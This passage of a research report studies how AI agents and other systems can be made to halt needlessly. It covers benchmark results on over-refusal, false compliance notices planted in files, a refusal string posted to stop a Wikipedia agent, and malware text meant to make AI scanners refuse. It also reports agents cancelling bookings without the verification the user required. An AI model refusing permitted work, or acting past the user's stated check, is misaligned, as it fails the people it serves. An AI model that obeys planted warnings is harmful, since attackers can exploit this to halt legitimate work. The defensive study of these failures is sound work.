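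In one task, the user wanted to cancel a booking only if a tool verified the traveller, but the tool kept returning errors. GPT-5 tried it four times and GPT-5.2 twice before refusing to cancel, so both failed closed. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 got the same errors but cancelled anyway, so they failed open. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the traveller's account instead of using the tool, decided that this was enough verification, and cancelled. Liu and colleagues count that as a failure because the user had asked for a particular check. Substituting another check might be reasonable if the tool has merely broken down, but it is dangerous if an attacker can disable a strong check so that the agent accepts a weak one.

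A good halting rule would be stricter for actions that are hard to undo, but Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents behaved this way. Agents refused 63% of the time when the task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and 62% of the time when it only involved writing a report. In tasks where the reason to stop came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had read it, so a lack of information was not the main problem.

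### What an instruction to be careful costs

The simplest way to make an agent stop more often is to tell it to. Liu and colleagues tested this on three models, with no attacker involved. They added a paragraph of instructions for agents to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

| Model | Rightly declined | Needlessly declined | Pairs correct |
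|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.0% → 75.1% | 5.4% → 11.5% | 40.1% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0% → 67.0% | 7.6% → 9.5% | 36.9% → 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% → 92.9% | 18.8% → 40.7% | 59.1% → 51.2% |

The instruction helped the two models that had been too ready to act. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the instruction made it refuse two in five of the tasks it should have carried out.

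Liu and colleagues analysed these results with the theory that Swets and colleagues applied to cancer screening, which measures separately how well someone tells danger from safety and how readily they raise the alarm. They calculated the ability to tell the two apart as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of correct refusals, F is the rate of needless ones, and z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. For Claude Opus 4.7, d′ hardly changed (1.73 to 1.77), so the model had mainly become more willing to refuse. For Gemini 3 Flash, d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so it had also become better at telling dangerous tasks from safe ones. Some of that gain may not carry over to other work, because Liu and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing which kinds of problem the test contained.

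Half the tasks in the test call for stopping, but in an ordinary office it might be one in a hundred. Over 10,000 tasks at that rate, the instruction would make Claude Opus 4.7 stop correctly on about 14 more tasks and needlessly on about 2,170 more. That is roughly 156 needless stops for each extra correct one, compared with about 19 for Gemini 3 Flash. The real numbers may be lower, because ordinary tasks are probably easier to tell apart than pairs that differ in one detail, but an instruction that improves one model may still make another almost unusable.

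Designers can try to control more finely when a model abstains by stating a threshold, such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests this on open models answering short questions. When the stated threshold was 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. The decision rules that economists study assume that the designer can set the threshold, and stating a number gave designers little control over it in these models. Answering questions is simpler than operating software, so agents may respond differently.

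### A false warning in a file

AgentAbstain contains no attackers. Xiao added the false compliance hold described at the start of the report to the 63 pairs of tasks that involve conflicting evidence or newly discovered risks. In 51 of these pairs, the agent would read the added text. For each pair, Xiao gave the agent the task it should carry out, once unchanged and once with the false hold.

Induced over-abstention is the share of pairs in which the agent completed the original task but failed the version with the false hold. Tasks that the agent failed even without the hold don't count, so ordinary incompetence isn't mistaken for a successful attack. Xiao measured the rate with the benchmark's usual instructions and again with an added instruction to put caution first.

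| Model | Usual instructions | Caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% (12–35%) | 64.7% (51–76%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% (17–41%) | 41.2% (29–55%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (4–21%) | 86.3% (74–93%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance variation in a sample of only 51 pairs. Xiao calculated them by Wilson's method, which includes every true rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/51) of r. Gemini 3 Flash failed in 5 of 51 pairs (9.8%) under the usual instructions. If its true rate were 21%, the largest difference allowed would be about 11 percentage points, so 9.8% would be only just close enough. The upper limit is therefore about 21%, and the lower limit, found the same way, is about 4%.

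The caution instruction appears to have made a difference for GPT-5.4, even though the two intervals overlap. The agent faced the same tasks both times, so Xiao could also count how many outcomes changed. With the false hold in place, GPT-5.4 completed 17 tasks under the usual instructions that it failed under the cautious ones, and the reverse never happened. If the instruction had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 17 going the same way would be 1 in 65,536.

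Some of those 17 failures may have had little to do with the false hold, because the caution instruction cut GPT-5.4's completion rate from 88% to 71% even when there was no false hold. This fits what Liu and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.7. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the original tasks under both sets of instructions. A developer who tested the caution instruction on Gemini using only ordinary work would have concluded that it had no downside, although it let a false notice stop 44 of the 49 tasks that the agent could otherwise complete.

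It is partly unsurprising that agents told to stop at any sign of risk did so. The experiment is mainly evidence against a rule that treats every warning as decisive, regardless of who wrote it. However, the false hold also stopped agents in 10% to 28% of pairs under the usual instructions, even though it was marked as unverified. Real forgers probably wouldn't disclose that, so real forgeries may stop agents more often.

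Xiao also tested whether agents respond to the danger itself or to alarming language. In seven pairs of document tasks, the file really was under a litigation hold, so it was evidence in a lawsuit and the agent should have left it alone. In each pair, one version gave a loud warning about the hold and the other gave only the facts, such as the case number and the subpoena. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped every time with the warning and never with only the facts. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with only the facts, and Gemini 3 Flash stopped 43% and 14% of the time, respectively.

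An agent like this is prone to both errors, because a forger can stop it with strong language, and it carries on despite a genuine danger described in plain language. But the evidence is thin. Only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared when Xiao repeated the test on publishing tasks. The strongly worded version also told the agent not to proceed, so the agents may have been responding to the command more than to the vocabulary.

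### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao's remedy is to make the agent check a warning before stopping. Each record has a label giving its source and how far to trust it. If a warning comes only from an untrustworthy source, the agent looks for confirmation in official records or in the content of the file. It stops if it finds any and otherwise continues the task.

The table shows how often agents completed tasks that contained a false hold. There were 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

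| Model | Type of task | Usual instructions | Caution first | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Analysis | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | Analysis | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Analysis | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Publishing | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | Publishing | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Publishing | 81% | 38% | 75% |

In the analysis tasks, checking did much better than putting caution first, but much of that improvement only undid the damage from the caution instruction. Compared with the usual instructions, checking helped DeepSeek V4 Pro in both kinds of task, helped GPT-5.4 slightly in one and hurt it in the other, and either made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash or hurt it slightly. The samples are too small to conclude much from these differences. For example, Gemini's drop from 81% to 75% in publishing comes from a single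 task.

A system that stops less often must still stop when it should. Xiao tested this with files that did contain confidential personal data, where an untrustworthy note correctly said so. Agents leaked the data in 9 of 21 publishing trials under the usual instructions and in 6 of 21 when they checked first. Although total leaks fell slightly, leaks by GPT-5.4 rose from two to three. In the analysis tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked nothing under the usual instructions but leaked once when it checked first. Seven trials per model are too few to show whether checking makes leaks more or less likely, but they do show that checking doesn't prevent all leaks.

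Another limitation is that Xiao supplied the labels. A company would have to work out for itself where each piece of text came from, and the experiment doesn't show how. Xiao also tested forged labels that made the false hold appear to come from an official system. They made little difference in the analysis tasks, because the agents consulted the approval record, which still contradicted the hold. In publishing, forged labels raised Gemini 3 Flash's abstention rate from 25% to 38%, while the other two models abstained slightly less often.

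Altering the approval record itself was far more effective, making agents abstain in 93% to 100% of the analysis tasks. They were right to abstain, since the official record now listed the approval as withdrawn. Checking therefore protects an agent only as well as the company protects its records. It still helps, because an approval register is harder to tamper with than a file the agent will read. This is like making a fake alarm harder to raise in the warehouse game.

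In the 12 pairs that Xiao had to leave out, the software discarded the added text, so the agent never saw it. This suggests a simpler defence, which is to restrict what the software accepts. A retail ordering system that takes only a product code, a quantity and a few other fixed fields prevents anyone, forger or honest colleague, from writing a warning.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) move the decision to halt partly outside the model. Their checkpoint examines each action just before the agent takes it and blocks it if something the action needs is missing. The agent then asks the user for a missing detail, makes one limited check of an uncertain fact, or requests approval for a commitment that nobody has authorised. If the check fails, the agent hands over to a person. In 144 scenarios with seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous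 actions and left the agent usable in 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios.

Such a checkpoint should be harder to trigger with a false notice, because it depends on whether the agent has what the action requires, such as an account number, and not on what a document says. An attacker would have to remove something the action needs or stop the agent from confirming it. Even then, the agent would ask a specific question that somebody could answer quickly, so the delay would be shorter than after a general halt.

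### Filters that block or stall legitimate work

Many AI services also use a safety filter, a separate model or program that blocks requests it classifies as unsafe. Security researchers have mostly studied how to get harmful requests past these filters. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied the opposite problem, in which an attacker makes the filter reject someone else's harmless requests, in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, which first appeared in 2024. Their attack caused Llama Guard 3, a filter that anyone can download, to block more than 97% of legitimate requests. The rate for GPT-4o, which relies on its own safety training, was below 16%.

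The comparison favours GPT-4o, because the researchers knew the inner workings of Llama Guard 3 but could only send queries to GPT-4o. When they attacked Llama Guard 3 using only queries, the attack still blocked between 51% and 87% of requests. The attacker in this study must also be able to alter what the victim's software sends. Someone with that access could crash the software instead, but users might mistake repeated refusals for normal behaviour and not look for an intruder.

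Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences. Both made the attack less effective, but largely by giving up the protection the filter was meant to provide. With either defence in place, the filter caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones, even when nobody was attacking.

Later researchers found that models refuse a good deal of legitimate work even when no attacker is involved. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional hackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making a system more secure. Defenders' questions look similar to attackers' because both have to discuss the same tools and weaknesses. This gives malware authors a motive to provoke such refusals.

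Students who said they had permission were refused more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6%. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and sent the same requests again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have caused some refusals, even if people mention permission mainly when asking for something sensitive. A model has some reason to discount a claim of authority it can't verify, since attackers make such claims too. However, Xiao's agents often obeyed an unverified claim that something was forbidden. These were different models, but if one system had both habits, unverified text could easily stop it and rarely restart it.

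A robot that ignores a warning can injure someone. Steinberg and Gal (*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, 2026) simulated household robots that take spoken commands and tested how four models responded to false spoken warnings. When the robots' instructions treated all speech as trustworthy, the most effective warnings stopped them 67.6% of the time on average. Telling the robots to treat everything they heard as unreliable cut this to 11.7%, but all four models then kept less than 7% of their response to real hazards.

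Counting only complete stops also made the defence look better than it was. The defence cut Qwen3-VL's rate of complete stops from 84% to 10%, but false warnings still coincided with some disruption in 98% of trials, because the robot kept acknowledging the warning instead of working. Some of this stalling also happened without any warning, so the attack did not cause all of it. Tests of halting systems should therefore measure lost work as well as halts, since an attacker who wants delay can get it from either.

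Giving the operator a separate channel did help. Averaged over all the warnings and instructions tested, false warnings stopped the robots 2% to 4% of the time when the operator typed commands and the microphone carried only background speech, and 5% to 14% of the time when both the commands and the background speech arrived as sound. The separate channel gave the models some evidence of a message's source that they didn't have to infer from its words. Steinberg and Gal didn't test stronger measures, such as verifying voices before the words reach the model or using independent sensors to detect people.

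A filter can also fail by taking too long. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target* that a time limit doesn't solve this, because an overloaded filter that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed denies service to legitimate users.

### From experiments to deployed systems

These experiments give better evidence about comparisons than about absolute rates. Xiao gave the same model the same tasks with and without the caution instruction, so the instruction very probably caused most of the difference. The rate at which a false notice stops Gemini 3 Flash could be higher or lower in real offices than the 86.3% Xiao measured. A real office might have colleagues who notice the delay and a system that marks outside text as untrusted. It might also have attackers who study the agent and adapt their messages, whereas Xiao used a fixed notice.

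The simulated environments in AgentAbstain are also simpler than a real company, because only the agent's actions change anything during a task. In a real company, a colleague may withdraw an approval after the agent has checked it but before the agent acts on it.

Most of the results come from a single attempt at each task, although agents don't always behave the same way twice. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed between runs on 16% of the tasks it should have declined. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figure was 37%. The overall scores moved by only a few percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out. The variation would still help an attacker who can plant a notice every day, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

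More capable models are not reliably better at declining tasks when they should. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at this than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but correctly declined fewer. Across all 17 models, an agent that could carry out the task it should complete in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the one it should not. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents on measures such as consistency and safety, also reports that recent gains in capability have improved reliability only slightly.

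The way developers score agents may be part of the reason. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that popular tests reward guessing, since an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks and one that stops to ask may get none. They cite the finding that some tests of web agents give zero for abstaining, the same score as for leaking a user's credit card details. Training against such tests would make agents harder to stop by making them ignore genuine reasons to stop as well as false ones.

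Xiao's experiment used a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026, and developers have since released more capable models. Nobody should assume that these are as easy to stop as their predecessors, or that they are much harder to stop. A company can test its own agent by running each task with no hold, with a genuine hold and with a false hold. It would need a fair number of trials, because even if a false hold failed to stop the agent in all of 73, by Wilson's interval false holds could still stop it up to 5% of the time. That figure would cover only the kinds of false hold that the company tried.

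## Cases in which someone triggered a halt on purpose

Outside the laboratory, people have stopped AI systems by planting text for them to read. Others have stopped trains by radio, and drones or mistaken reports of drones have closed airports.

### Malware that an AI scanner would refuse to read

In June 2026, security researchers found a passage about weapons at the start of malware belonging to Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and other credentials. The worm spreads through packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public libraries. Many companies now have a language model read unfamiliar packages before anyone installs them, and the passage was there to stop the model from reading the rest.

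*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical analysis of malware whose author put text mentioning nuclear and biological weapons inside a comment. The computer skips comments when it runs the program, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the file.

In an older version of this trick, the attacker plants text claiming that the file is a harmless test and asks the model for a clean verdict. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, points out that the new passage contained no request for a verdict. It only had to look like something that AI services block.

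Whether this helps the author depends on what the scanner does when the model refuses to read a file. Some automated scanners fail open, meaning they treat "no answer" as "nothing found", so the refusal forces that default and lets the malware in. If the scanner instead sets aside every file the model refuses to read, the passage hurts its author by drawing attention to a package that might otherwise have passed.

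Cohen gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis every time, in the chatbot, over a direct connection and in a coding agent. Gemini's filter blocked it over a direct connection but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted passage and the hidden code.

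The blocked models could recognise malware as well as the others. Cohen saw some of their answers start to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted the text and replaced it with a refusal. The filter therefore removed the evidence that the company had set up the scanner to find.

Conventional detection still worked. The package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which have no reason to run anything, yet it launched a script when installed. The script unscrambled a large block of text and ran it as code. A simple program can look for signs like these without understanding the file, so a passage about weapons does not affect it. According to the analysis Schneier quotes, searching for known patterns and watching how a program behaves remain effective.

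Endor Labs quarantined six other packages from the same family within 30 minutes of their release on 8 June, according to its *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026). The attackers had uploaded them with an unusual tool, which was an immediate warning sign. But the campaign was large, and SecurityWeek put the total at 471 malicious files.

Writing the passage took the attacker almost no effort. The people at risk were developers whose credentials the worm would steal. Cohen's tests show that the passage could stop some models, but they don't show how many companies' scanners it got past in practice.

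Cohen recommends that companies never count a refusal as a pass, and instead send the file to a conventional scanner, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run without doing damage) or a person. Cohen also recommends treating text written to manipulate a scanner as a sign of malice in itself.

Quarantining refused files could create a new way to cause trouble. Many packages accept contributions from strangers, so someone could slip a passage about weapons into a legitimate package and get it quarantined. Sending refused files for a second check is safer than quarantining them indefinitely, because a legitimate package is then delayed only until the check is done.

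### The string that stopped Claude

Anthropic runs filters that can cut off a reply from its model, Claude, partway through. Developers who build programs on Claude need to test how their programs handle this, preferably without writing something dangerous. An earlier version of *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's instructions for developers, therefore included a string of characters that developers could use to trigger a refusal.

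The string worked no matter who wrote it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could leave it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and shared chats. Many programs resend the whole conversation to Claude with each new message, so a single copy of the string would cause repeated refusals until somebody removed it.

Some people could gain more than a delay by triggering a halt. Frichette describes a customer who puts the string into their own messages to stop a Claude-based program from checking whether they are following the rules. Stopping your own request is usually harmless, but here it would let the customer avoid a check that protects other people.

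Not everyone who used the string meant to do harm. The software blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of their blog. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat stopped. This use is closer to self-defense than to sabotage, although it also blocks readers who only want a summary.

In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor posted the string on the talk page where editors could leave messages for tom, an agent that ran on Claude. The editor added a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". After that, every scheduled session in which the agent fetched the page ended at once. The details come from *The Refusal String Attack*, a post by the agent itself under the name clawtom.

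Anyone with a Wikipedia account could have created the problem in a minute, but finding the cause took twelve hours. The sessions ended without an error message, as they might have after a timeout or a bug. The first clue was a series of policy violations in the logs, which made it look as if the agent was doing something wrong. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task didn't help, because its stored history already contained the string. The operator fixed the problem by clearing that history and adding code that replaces the string before Claude can read it.

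Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a later version of the instructions, leaves it out. According to the newest version, again titled *Handle streaming refusals*, each refusal now comes with a category and an explanation, which make a halt easier to diagnose. The page also warns that a refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, so a monitoring system that only counts errors will miss it.

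Developers can now have a refused request retried automatically on a different Claude model. An attacker who triggers a false alarm then gains very little, because the work continues. If the request was dangerous, the outcome depends on whether the second model is as strict as the first.

Disabling the string removed the easiest way to stop Claude, but not the only one. A month later, Cohen's team was looking at malware that stopped it with an ordinary passage about weapons. Anthropic could disable the string without losing any protection because it was only a test. Removing the filter for weapons requests would lose protection, so Anthropic has to make the filter better at telling a request for help with weapons from a file that merely mentions them.

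### Three tones on the Polish railways

Polish trains have radios that apply the emergency brake when they receive a "radio-stop" signal. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes the signal in Gizmodo's *Poland's railways halted by a simple radio hack* as three consecutive tones. It is unencrypted, and the sender doesn't have to prove who they are. This helps in an emergency because a railway worker who sees a lorry stuck on the line can stop every train in range without entering a password.

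Anyone else with a transmitter can do the same. According to Hackaday's *Polish railways fall victim to cheap radio attack* (2023), the equipment costs less than $100. Protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis with something a little cheaper, traffic cones placed on the bonnets, but the radio signal works from a distance. Its sender can be anywhere within range, and is harder to catch than someone who pulls the emergency handle on board a train.

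On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent a false emergency signal in north-western Poland that delayed more than 20 train services. More false signals followed in other regions over the weekend, and railway staff heard the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin on their radios. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend. False signals stopped another 25 trains the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

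Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that police detained two men, aged 24 and 29, in Białystok on the Sunday. One was a serving police officer. Prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning, and they faced up to eight years in prison.

Poles disagreed about the motive. The security website Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks and said it was surprising that nobody had thought of it sooner, given the tension on the country's borders. A deputy interior minister, Paweł Szefernaker, saw them as an attempt to destabilise Poland before the election on 15 October. Someone trying to destabilise the country wants people to feel that their railways aren't safe, and for that purpose playing the anthem may have mattered as much as stopping the trains. Restarting the trains quickly limits the delay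 but does less to reduce that fear.

The railway operator said that the false signals had not put passengers in danger, so in that sense the fallback worked. In a later, more worrying case, police and security officers in Wrocław arrested a 57-year-old man on 3 April 2025. He had been using the signal to stop trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. The Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), said he had created a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. The agency's statement doesn't explain how, but passengers would be harder to evacuate from a bridge than from a station. How safe a stopped train is depends partly on where it stops, which the person sending the signal can choose.

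During the 2023 attacks, the railways already planned to move to a more secure digital radio system by 2025, keeping the old one for shunting and a few other uses. The Wrocław arrest shows that the old signal could still stop trains 19 months later. Until a railway can authenticate its stop signals, it has to rely mainly on catching the people who misuse them, and the security agency alone spent several months on the Wrocław case.

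### Airports closed by reports of drones

Somebody clearly sent a signal in the Polish cases, but when airports close because of drones, it is often unclear whether there was an attacker.

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick Airport reported drones near the runway, and the airport suspended flights. It stayed closed for most of the next day and a half because new sightings came in whenever it prepared to reopen. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, disrupting Christmas travel for some 140,000 passengers.

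The police never found a culprit. They arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them compensation. During the investigation, a senior detective said there might never have been a drone. His force soon backed away from the remark. When it closed the case in 2019, it said 109 of the sightings had come from credible witnesses, including a pilot and airport staff, but no confirmed photograph or video of the drone has emerged.

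The police search may have added to the apparent evidence of an intruder. Officers flew their own drones to look for it, and their chief constable later acknowledged that witnesses might have seen some of these. A search can therefore prolong a halt if the people reporting danger can't tell the searchers from the threat.

A drone that hits an airliner could kill hundreds of people, and nobody can prove that there is no drone in a dark sky. If every reported sighting keeps the runway closed, the airport can reopen only when the reports stop. Anyone who wanted to prolong the closure would not need a drone, because a few convincing phone calls might be enough.

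In 2025, reports of drones closed airports in several European countries. Copenhagen and Oslo airports closed for several hours on 22 September. Other Danish airports closed in the following days, Munich's in early October and Brussels's in early November. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack on Denmark's critical infrastructure so far. She would not rule out Russian involvement, which Russia denied.

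Many of that autumn's sightings across Europe remain unconfirmed, and some turned out to be ordinary aircraft, though this doesn't show that all of them were mistakes. News of one closure leads more people to watch the sky and report strange lights, so someone who flew a real drone once could cause several more closures without flying it again. A closure does the same harm to passengers and airlines whether or not a drone was there, but jamming equipment only helps against real drones.

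After the Gatwick closure, Britain widened the no-fly zone for drones around airports, and the airport bought equipment to detect them. The wider zone deters careless hobbyists. The detection equipment should help more with false alarms, because the airport can use it to check sightings. In 2025, Denmark banned civilian drones for several days while it hosted European leaders. The ban made it easier to interpret any drone that did appear, but it couldn't help a witness tell a drone from a distant aeroplane.

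### Heating that failed by restarting

Massacci uses the example of a network attack that left two blocks of flats in Lappeenranta, Finland, without heating in 2016. The attack was deliberate, but the attackers probably didn't mean to turn off the heating. They sent a flood of internet traffic through the computers that controlled the buildings' heating and hot water. *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), an annual review by the Finnish communications regulator, Viestintävirasto, says that criminals were using these computers to attack a target outside Finland.

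The traffic overloaded the computers, and their fallback was to restart. Restarting clears many software faults, but it doesn't reduce incoming traffic, so they soon failed again. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* reports that they restarted repeatedly and the heating never had time to work. Whether they restarted because of the load or, as Massacci says, to restore a lost connection, the fallback could succeed only once the attack was over.

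The attack harmed the residents, who lost heat and hot water when temperatures in Finland were below freezing. Reports differ on how long the disruption lasted. The chief executive of Valtia, the company that managed the buildings, estimated that the attack ran from late October to 3 November, while Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) says the heat and hot water were off from 3 to 4 November. Both could be right if the attack began before the heating failed.

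Maintenance staff didn't recognise the cause at first because they had little or no training in network attacks. The repair was simple. According to OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016), a technician went to the buildings and disconnected the equipment from the internet until somebody could filter out the malicious traffic. Valtia also moved the systems behind firewalls. The regulator already knew about the weakness. It had searched Finnish networks for unprotected automation systems that May and found much the same as in earlier years.

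Making a halt less rewarding deterred the rival in the warehouse game, but it would not have deterred these attackers, who gained nothing from the cold flats. A better fallback would still have protected the residents. If a simple thermostat had kept the water warm while the computer restarted, the residents might not have noticed the attack.

### A shutdown that exposed intruders

The most important case in favour of halting is a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Intruders got into the plant's network and reached its safety system, which shuts the plant down if the ordinary controls let pressure or temperature become dangerous. StJohn-Green's *If it is not secure, it is not safe* calls this the first reported cyberattack on such a system. Security researchers later named the malware Triton.

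The plant used safety controllers that do every calculation three times and compare the results. The intruders seem to have made a mistake while installing their own code. The comparison failed, and because the controllers could no longer verify that they were working properly, they shut the plant down. Engineers investigating the shutdown found the malware.

Nobody has established what the intruders were planning, but StJohn-Green thinks a major accident is a likely aim. A disgruntled employee who wanted to make a storage tank overflow would have to defeat both the control system that regulates the level and the safety system that responds when it gets too high. Attacking a safety system takes a lot of time and skill, and someone who only wanted to interrupt production would have had easier ways. The intruders may also have wanted to save the ability for a political crisis, which would be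 less alarming in the short run but still dangerous.

Judged by the chemical process alone, the shutdown looked like a spurious trip, and the company lost production. But if the controllers had kept running when their results disagreed, the intruders could have corrected their mistake and stayed hidden, and the plant might have had no working protection in an emergency. The halt helped the defenders here because the intruders needed the plant to keep running until they were ready.

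According to an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in 2022, the Triton malware caused two emergency shutdowns at a refinery in 2017. The first, in June, didn't lead anyone to the intruders, who remained in the network until the second, in August. A halt gives a warning only if somebody finds out why it happened before restarting the system. A quick restart, which works well against a prankster, may therefore give a more serious attacker another chance.

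### What case reports leave out

When someone succeeds in triggering a halt, it tends to be visible. Thousands of people notice when an airport closes, and journalists write about it. If a rival firm considers faking an alarm and decides it isn't worth the expense, nobody hears about it. Nobody reports the collision that would have happened if a driver had ignored a genuine stop signal, either. A collection of cases will therefore make halting under doubt look more harmful and less useful than it is.

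Reports of false radio signals on the Polish railways don't count the accidents that genuine signals prevent, so they can't show whether the system saves more time than it loses. Suppose each of the nearly 100 trains affected that August weekend carried 200 people and lost an hour. Together, the passengers lost 20,000 hours. A person who dies at 40 may lose another 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours. On these assumptions, the radio signal would make up for the lost time if it prevented one such death for every 17 weekends like that one. It may prevent far more deaths than that, or far fewer.

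Some successful attacks are also missing. StJohn-Green notes that attacks on infrastructure are under-reported, either because nobody detects them or because neither the attacker nor the victim wants publicity. Others are mistaken for ordinary faults, as the first shutdown in Saudi Arabia was. The agent on Wikipedia would have looked merely unreliable if its operator had given up after eleven hours. So the cases can show that an attack is possible and what it did, but not how common such attacks are or whether a given system should stop less readily.

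| Case | What the attacker needed | What the system did | Who bore the harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with weapons text, 2026 | A passage of text | Some AI scanners refused to read the file | Potentially, developers whose scanners treated a refusal as a pass | Researchers advised sending refused files for a second check |
| Refusal string on a talk page, 2026 | One Wikipedia edit | The agent's sessions ended without an error message | The agent's operator, who lost twelve hours | The operator filtered out the string, and Anthropic later disabled it |
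| Polish trains, 2023 | A radio costing under $100 | Trains braked to a stop | Passengers and railway companies | Police made arrests, and a move to secure radio was already planned |
| Airports, 2018 and 2025 | A drone, or possibly only a report of one | Airports suspended flights | Passengers and airlines | Gatwick bought detection equipment, and governments restricted drones |
| Finnish heating, 2016 | A flood of internet traffic aimed at someone else | Controllers restarted repeatedly | Residents of two blocks of flats | The building manager put the controllers behind firewalls |
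| Triton, 2017 | Long and skilled preparation | Safety controllers shut the plant down | The plant's owner, who lost production, and the intruders, who lost their cover | Engineers found the malware after the second shutdown |

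## Accidents caused by stopping and by failing to stop

Accidents that involved no attacker show the harm that can come from halting needlessly or from carrying on. They also give an idea of how much harm an attacker could do by creating the same doubt on purpose.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When its software is uncertain, a car can also send remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars then stood in the road waiting for a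 reply.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors that the cars coped at first. As the evening went on, the cars reached more dark junctions and their requests increasingly overloaded the remote checks.

Delays in a queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, a car usually waits only a few seconds for someone to become free. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait 15 minutes.

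SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars may have stopped more than once, so the number of cars may be lower. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

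Emergency staff also had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

A car parked at the kerb would have met all the conditions for a safe halt, but a car stopped in a junction failed several because the ambulance needed the road, nobody could clear it in time, and hundreds of other cars had stopped too. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a post at Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet. Staff might therefore have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the company's software treats each car separately.

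Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. The cars seem to have behaved as Waymo intended. But a car that stops and asks for help needs enough people to respond, so the number of staff was part of the safety design.

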